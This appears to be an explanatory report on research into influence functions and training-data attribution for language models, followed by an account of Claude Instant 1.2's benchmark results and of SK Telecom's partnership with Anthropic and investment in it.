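Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on data with known categories and tested whether influence estimates could be used to trace an answer to training examples of the same category. When half the examples were harmful, this worked in 82.5% to 95% of cases. When only 8% were harmful, it worked in 0.1% to 21%, while a simple comparison of the models' internal representations worked in at least 96%. Influence functions did well on arithmetic problems but poorly on most other tasks.

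Li and colleagues gave three reasons, which apply to the 2023 study to different degrees:

- **Approximation error.** If most curvatures are near zero, damping swamps them and the correction for curvature has almost no effect. But the correction did matter in Grosse and colleagues' test on their 810-million-parameter model. Without it, the top texts had no noticeable relationship to the query.
- **Uncertain convergence.** It is hard to tell when fine-tuning has reached a minimum. This objection has less force against the 2023 study, because the PBRF does not require one.
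- **Parameters and behavior.** Harmful and harmless fine-tuning changed the parameters by about the same amount, yet only the harmful data made a model unsafe. This is a weak objection to influence scores, because they take into account the direction of a change as well as its size.

Li and colleagues also studied fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added parameters, and they did not test EK-FAC, so their results do not directly test the 2023 study. But their warning about persuasive case studies applies to it, because Grosse and colleagues judged most of their results by reading the top-ranked texts.

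Facts allow a stricter test, because a text either states a fact or does not. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang and colleagues (2024) extended attribution to an 8-billion-parameter model and 160 billion tokens of training text. Their method, TrackStar, found texts that stated a fact less well than BM25, a search-engine formula based on shared words. Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and found a supporting document among the top 500 for only 30% to 55% of factual queries. *Under the Influence*, by Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), includes both results in its review of earlier work.

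A text can state a fact without being the reason a model knows it, so a word-matching search formula such as BM25 may be best at finding such texts without explaining the model's knowledge. The benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025) reduced the advantage of word matching by consistently corrupting the facts in its training data. Attribution methods then beat BM25, and in retraining experiments, removing the examples they had picked changed the models' factual answers the most.

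Sindlinger and colleagues based their test on retraining. They trained small GPT-2-type models twice, once on a full corpus and once without the sentences that showed a chosen grammatical pattern or stated a chosen fact. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, which linked the correct answers to the missing sentences. They then counted how many of the ten top-ranked sentences showed the pattern or stated the fact. To sharpen the ranking, they subtracted each sentence's influence on a wrong version of the test item from its influence on the right one.

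The best results ranged from 86% for phrases such as "there are few" to 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". BM25 found the reflexive pronouns every time. For facts, the best result was 35%. Many of the misses were still relevant. For example, a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences for facts mentioned only one of the fact's two names, and 19% mentioned both. This resembles the Zorald Pfaff result, where a name on its own had some influence.

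The researchers trained each of these models only once, on at most 5.6 billion tokens. They also used a version of the method without EK-FAC's refitted eigenvalues. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts by less than four percentage points, which left few facts to test. The results may therefore understate what EK-FAC can find in a large model. Still, they are a reason to treat a list of top texts as leads, some of which will be wrong.

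In 2024 Bae and colleagues introduced SOURCE, which estimates influence by following the steps of training instead of using only the finished model. Sindlinger and colleagues say this approach promises to match retraining more closely but is hard to scale to many queries. Researchers often check such methods by retraining a model on many random subsets of the data and comparing its outputs with the predictions. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) offers ways to do this check with substantially less computation.

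Researchers have also applied attribution to fine-tuning, which the 2023 study left out. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning. The interpretability company Goodfire studied a harmful behavior that emerged when the open model OLMo 2 learned from preferences between pairs of answers. Its researchers ranked the training pairs, removed the top 30,000 or swapped their labels, and trained the model again. Attribution estimates remain unreliable for fine-tuning too. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing the data.

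*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) links training data to a general behavior instead of a single answer. According to their summary, a simpler technique from Anthropic's later research on "persona vectors" approximates their method and runs more than 20 times faster. That technique is related to influence functions but starts from a model's internal representations.

In 2023 Anthropic called influence functions a "top-down" approach, which starts from a model's behavior, and expected it to eventually connect with "bottom-up" research on individual circuits. Anthropic suggested that splitting influence scores by layer and token could help researchers make that connection and trace a pattern of generalization to particular neurons and circuits.

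## Claude Instant 1.2 and the SK Telecom deal: company statements and the later record

Anthropic released Claude Instant 1.2 on 9 August 2023, the day after it announced the influence functions study. It also published scores on two tests and a short safety claim. Its post described the model as "lower-priced" but did not give a price.

### Claude Instant 1.2

Both tests were public. Codex HumanEval measures skill at writing Python code. The model gets the opening line of a function and a description of what the function should do. It writes the rest, and a computer runs the code to check that it works. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. For example, if a baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and half as many in the afternoon, how many does the baker sell that day? Only the final answer counts. The clips problem in the influence functions study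 came from GSM8K.

Anthropic's *Claude 2*, the July announcement of the stronger model, makes a wider comparison possible:

| Model | Codex HumanEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1.1 | 52.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 58.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude 1.3 | 56.0% | 85.2% |
| Claude 2 | 71.2% | 88.0% |

Claude Instant 1.2, the cheaper model, outperformed Claude 1.3, which had been Anthropic's stronger model until July. It nearly matched Claude 2 in maths but scored 12.5 points lower in coding.

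The maths gain is more reliable than the coding gain. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so 5.8 points means about 76 more correct answers, and chance in which problems were selected would shift a score by only about two points. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the gain is about ten problems, or six points, and chance could shift either score by seven or eight points. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than these margins suggest, because both versions answered the same problems.

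Anthropic also wrote that the new version "hallucinates less and is more resistant to jailbreaks". A model hallucinates when it presents something false as fact, such as a court case that never took place. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get an answer the model would normally refuse, for instance by disguising a dangerous request as a scene in a novel. As evidence, Anthropic cited its automated red-teaming, in which a computer sends a model many prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and scores the replies.

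In July, Anthropic had described an internal test of this kind. It used a large set of harmful prompts and an automated scorer, and staff regularly checked the results by hand. On that test, Claude 2 did twice as well as Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses. The August post has a chart of safety results, captioned "Lower is better", but no explanation of how many prompts Anthropic used, what counted as a failure, or whether this was the July test. Anthropic's *Model Card and Evaluations for Claude Models* covers a range of safety tests but focuses on Claude 2, and Anthropic did not intend it as a scientific paper.

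A test built from harmful prompts can measure resistance to jailbreaks, but it is a poor measure of hallucination because models also hallucinate when people ask harmless questions. And a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. The safety claim may well be true, but Anthropic gave readers no way to judge the size of the improvement.

Outside ratings exist only for the model's capability. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one index. Its page *Claude Instant* lists a score of 114 for the model, compared with 117 for Claude 2 and 122 for OpenAI's GPT-4. At its release, the model ranked 4th of the 21 that Epoch AI tracked, a high rank for a model that The Decoder's *Claude Instant 1.2 shows notable gains in math, coding, reasoning, and safety* described as a competitor to other companies' entry-level products. By mid-2026 it ranked 200th of 247,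 and the best model scored 173. The rating is not fully independent of Anthropic, because the 87% GSM8K result in Epoch AI's data matches Anthropic's own.

Anthropic told developers on 4 September 2024 that it would retire the model, and retired it on 6 November, just under 15 months after its release. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* recommends Claude 3.5 Haiku as the replacement. Requests to the retired model now fail, and Anthropic never published its parameters, so outside researchers can no longer check the safety claim.

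### The agreement with SK Telecom

SK Telecom announced its $100 million investment four days after the release of Claude Instant 1.2. The investment added to the stake its venture arm had bought in the May funding round. Tech Monitor reported that SK Telecom had not confirmed the value of its total stake.

The two companies also agreed to build the Telco model by fine-tuning Claude on feedback from SK Telecom's experts. Anthropic said the intended uses included customer service, marketing, sales and consumer applications. Baek writes in *SK Telecom invests $100. mil in US AI startup Anthropic* that SK Telecom would also sell Claude to Korean businesses as an official partner.

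Accounts of the model's languages differ. SK Telecom listed Korean, English, Japanese and Spanish in its English-language release, and Anthropic listed the same four "and more". But Baek quoted SK Telecom as also promising German and Arabic. The two extra languages fit SK Telecom's plans abroad, since in July 2023 it had formed the Global Telco AI Alliance with Deutsche Telekom of Germany, e& of the United Arab Emirates and Singtel of Singapore.

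The alliance planned a shared "Telco AI Platform" on which each member could build services for its own customers without having to develop a language model. *SK Telecom invests $100m in Anthropic to boost AI innovation* (Tomás, 2023) reported that SK Telecom and Anthropic intended to bring their model to this platform. If that had worked, a model trained with one Korean carrier's help could have reached customers in several regions.

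SK Telecom planned to use Claude alongside other models. *SKT Advances Multi-LLM... Targeting Generative AI Market for Enterprise and Public Use*, in The Asia Business Daily, describes the strategy the company presented on 23 August, ten days after announcing the investment. SK Telecom would use its own model for conversation and customer centers, Anthropic's for ethical responses and long texts, and one from the Korean company Konan for its extensive Korean data. Later that year, Deutsche Telekom and SK Telecom announced that they would develop a telecom model with several AI companies, including Anthropic and Meta, and that they expected a first version in early 2024.

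### What became of the Telco model

The alliance moved slowly. In June 2024, its four founders and the Japanese carrier SoftBank signed an agreement to set up a joint venture, with equal investments, to develop telecom models (Deutsche Telekom's *Global Telco AI Alliance* (2024)). In March 2025, SK Telecom's chief executive, Ryu Young-sang, still described developing such a model as the venture's core project, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SKT-led Telecom Alliance GTAA Accelerates LLM Development* (2025).

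SK Telecom made more progress with a model for its own use. In April 2024 it said it was training general models (its in-house A.X, OpenAI's GPT and Claude) on Korean telecom terms and its internal guidelines. The company expected to finish in June and to bring the result into its customer center within the year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SKT to Launch Telco LLM in June*. CDO Magazine's *South Korean Telecom Major to Launch Telco-Specific LLM, to Monetize in 2024* (2024) reported that Ryu spoke of performance 35% better than GPT-4's.

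SK Telecom began a trial in its customer service operation in mid-October 2024. One tool let agents search for information by asking questions in ordinary language, and another sorted documents customers sent in. The company called the underlying model "proprietary" and credited "leading global LLM companies" without naming Anthropic. In March 2025 it confirmed that the customer center was using a version fine-tuned from Claude, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SKT Innovates Customer Support with Telco LLM Based on Generative AI 'Claude'*. The 2023 plan had therefore produced a working product for at least one of its intended uses.

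Both companies published figures on its performance. Anthropic's *SK Telecom enhances customer support for millions of Koreans with Claude* gives three:

- Agents rated the model's answers during calls 34% higher. SK Telecom said the comparison was with its earlier service.
- The share of low-quality answers was 68% lower than with the model before fine-tuning.
- The quality of work done after calls, such as summaries and to-do lists, was about 89% of what human agents achieved.

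The second figure is the most relevant to fine-tuning, but it is hard to interpret without the starting share. A 68% fall could mean a drop from 50 bad answers in a hundred to 16, or from 5 to fewer than 2. The first figure combines the effects of fine-tuning, a new search system and everything else SK Telecom had changed.

In a separate, better-documented trial with Amazon's cloud division, AWS, engineers fine-tuned Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to answer questions from SK Telecom's technical documents. They measured the results with ROUGE-3, which counts how many three-word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer. According to AWS's *SK Telecom improves telco-specific Q&A by fine-tuning Anthropic’s Claude models*, better prompts alone raised the score by 38%, and better prompts plus fine-tuning raised it by 58%. Fine-tuning therefore raised the score about 14% above the level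 reached with better prompts alone (1.58 / 1.38 ≈ 1.14).

This trial led to a misleading claim by Anthropic co-founder Benjamin Mann. In *With Fast-Evolving AI, Experimentation and Trials Are a Must* (2025), an interview before SK Telecom's AI conference in November 2025, he said that training on SK Telecom's documents had improved the model's "accuracy" by 58%. The published interview links to the AWS article, where 58% is the gain in ROUGE-3, which measures how many three-word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer. A wrong answer can therefore score higher than a correct one. If the reference answer is "roaming is free in Japan", the wrong answer "roaming is free in Jordan" shares two of its three three-word sequences, while the correct answer "you pay nothing extra there" shares none.

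AWS reported a 71% gain in how accurately the model cited its sources, again without stating the starting level. Prompts alone accounted for 53%.

Human evaluation shows more clearly what fine-tuning contributed. Evaluators ranked answers from four versions of the model without knowing which was which. The version without fine-tuning scored 84 out of a possible 160 points, and one trained on 500 examples scored 85. Training on 2,000 examples raised the score to 114, while a version trained on 500 real examples and 1,500 written by Claude scored 112. This supports Mann's other point, that a carrier does not need huge amounts of data to adapt Claude, although 500 examples were evidently too few. AWS called the project a proof of concept, so its results do not show how well the customer center's system works.

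There is no sign that many carriers adopted the Telco model. Mann said that carriers around the world could use "TelClaude", as SK Telecom called it in the interview, in Korean, English, Japanese and Spanish, but he did not name any carrier other than SK Telecom that was doing so. Anthropic's case study covers only SK Telecom's customer center. By then SK Telecom was also leading a consortium to develop a "sovereign" Korean foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model under domestic control.

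Anthropic's business in Korea also grew beyond SK Telecom in 2026, when it opened an office in Seoul and announced new Korean partnerships. Lee reports that Samsung SDS agreed in July to roll out Claude to about 70,000 employees at 20 Samsung companies. LG CNS, an IT services company, adopted Claude in June and has since brought it to other LG companies and outside clients. In October, LG CNS became Anthropic's first "preferred partner" in Korea. By 2026 other companies were doing much of the work of selling Claude to Korean businesses, a role SK Telecom had expected to play in 2023.

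### What the stake is worth

SK Telecom's investment did far better than Claude Instant 1.2. The company bought more shares in the first half of 2026, when Anthropic raised $65 billion in its Series H round. SK Telecom's chief executive said it received the offer because it was an early investor, according to 안 (2026), in *SKT, 美 앤트로픽 추가 투자…"전략적 협력 이어갈 것*.

Korean news reports disagree slightly on the price. 성 (2026), in *'초대어' 美 앤트로픽 IPO 임박⋯SKT 주가 92% '껑충'*, reported that SK Telecom paid about 133.9 billion won for 157,189 shares, which brought its holding to 3,860,330 at the end of June. 전 (2026), in *앤트로픽 상장 앞둔 SKT...지분 매각·AI 투자 재원에 달린 셈법*, cited SK Telecom's half-year report and put the purchase at 139.9 billion won. The higher figure is probably right, because it fits the accounts exactly. In billions of won:

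1,376.2 (value at the end of 2025) + 139.9 (new shares) + 1,988.9 (rise in value) = 3,505.0 (value at the end of June)

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic split each share into ten. It listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November at $83 a share, above the range of $70 to $78 it had given nine days earlier. The shares reached $115.10 during the first day and closed at $97.17, as 유 (2026), in *앤트로픽 상장에 투자자도 '잭팟'···SKT 지분 5조원, 아마존·구글은 479조원*, reported. If SK Telecom had neither bought nor sold since June, its stake at the close was worth:

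3,860,330 × 10 = 38,603,300 shares

38,603,300 × $97.17 ≈ $3.75 billion

Lee gives the same value. Some reports put the number of shares higher, at about 40 million, because terms protecting early investors from dilution may have entitled SK Telecom to extra shares. That would make the stake worth about $3.89 billion, but SK Telecom has not confirmed it.

Lee puts SK Telecom's total investment at about $200 million, which gives a return of roughly 19 times on the $3.75 billion stake. Using only the $100 million of August 2023 would overstate the return at 37.5 times, because the stake also includes the venture arm's earlier investment and the shares from 2026.

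That average combines very different returns on SK Telecom's 2026 purchase and its earlier investments. At about 1,500 won to the dollar, the 2026 purchase cost about $93 million, nearly half the total, but supplied only 4% of the shares, worth about $153 million at the first day's close. The other 96% had cost roughly $107 million and were worth about $3.6 billion, more than thirty times as much. The public figures are too rough to separate the August 2023 investment from the venture arm's.

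This gain is unrealized. SK Telecom's statements about selling its stake have shifted in tone over 2026. In June the chief executive said the company had no immediate plan to sell because it had no financial difficulties and wanted to keep working with Anthropic. On 28 October, *SKT, 지분가치 4.5조~6조* (정, 2026) still quoted the position in its headline as no sale, with cooperation as the main purpose. A week later, on the third-quarter earnings call, the chief financial officer said any decision would depend on the company's business ties with Anthropic, market conditions and its need for investment funds. Proceeds could go to long-term projects, including AI data centers.

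After the listing, Lee wrote that SK Telecom was weighing a sale. Four days earlier, 전 had cited a telecom industry source who said the company was not considering one at the time. The two accounts probably differ only in wording, because the finance chief had described how SK Telecom would decide but had not announced a review. In July 2026, SK Telecom and Anthropic signed a preliminary agreement to cooperate on very large AI data centers in Korea, which could make Anthropic a major customer of SK Telecom. 전 found no confirmation that a binding contract had followed.

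SK Telecom probably cannot sell its Anthropic shares yet. An analyst at Yuanta Securities expects the restriction on selling them to end in mid-May 2027, according to 성 (2026), in *'앤트로픽 수혜주' 엇갈린 주가⋯SKT 울고 LG씨엔에스 웃었다*. That article, from early December, mentions no sale. It puts the stake at about 0.2% of Anthropic and cites industry estimates that value it at between 3.5 trillion and 5 trillion won. SK Telecom's own shares had fallen about 10% since the listing, as investors who had bought them in anticipation took profits.
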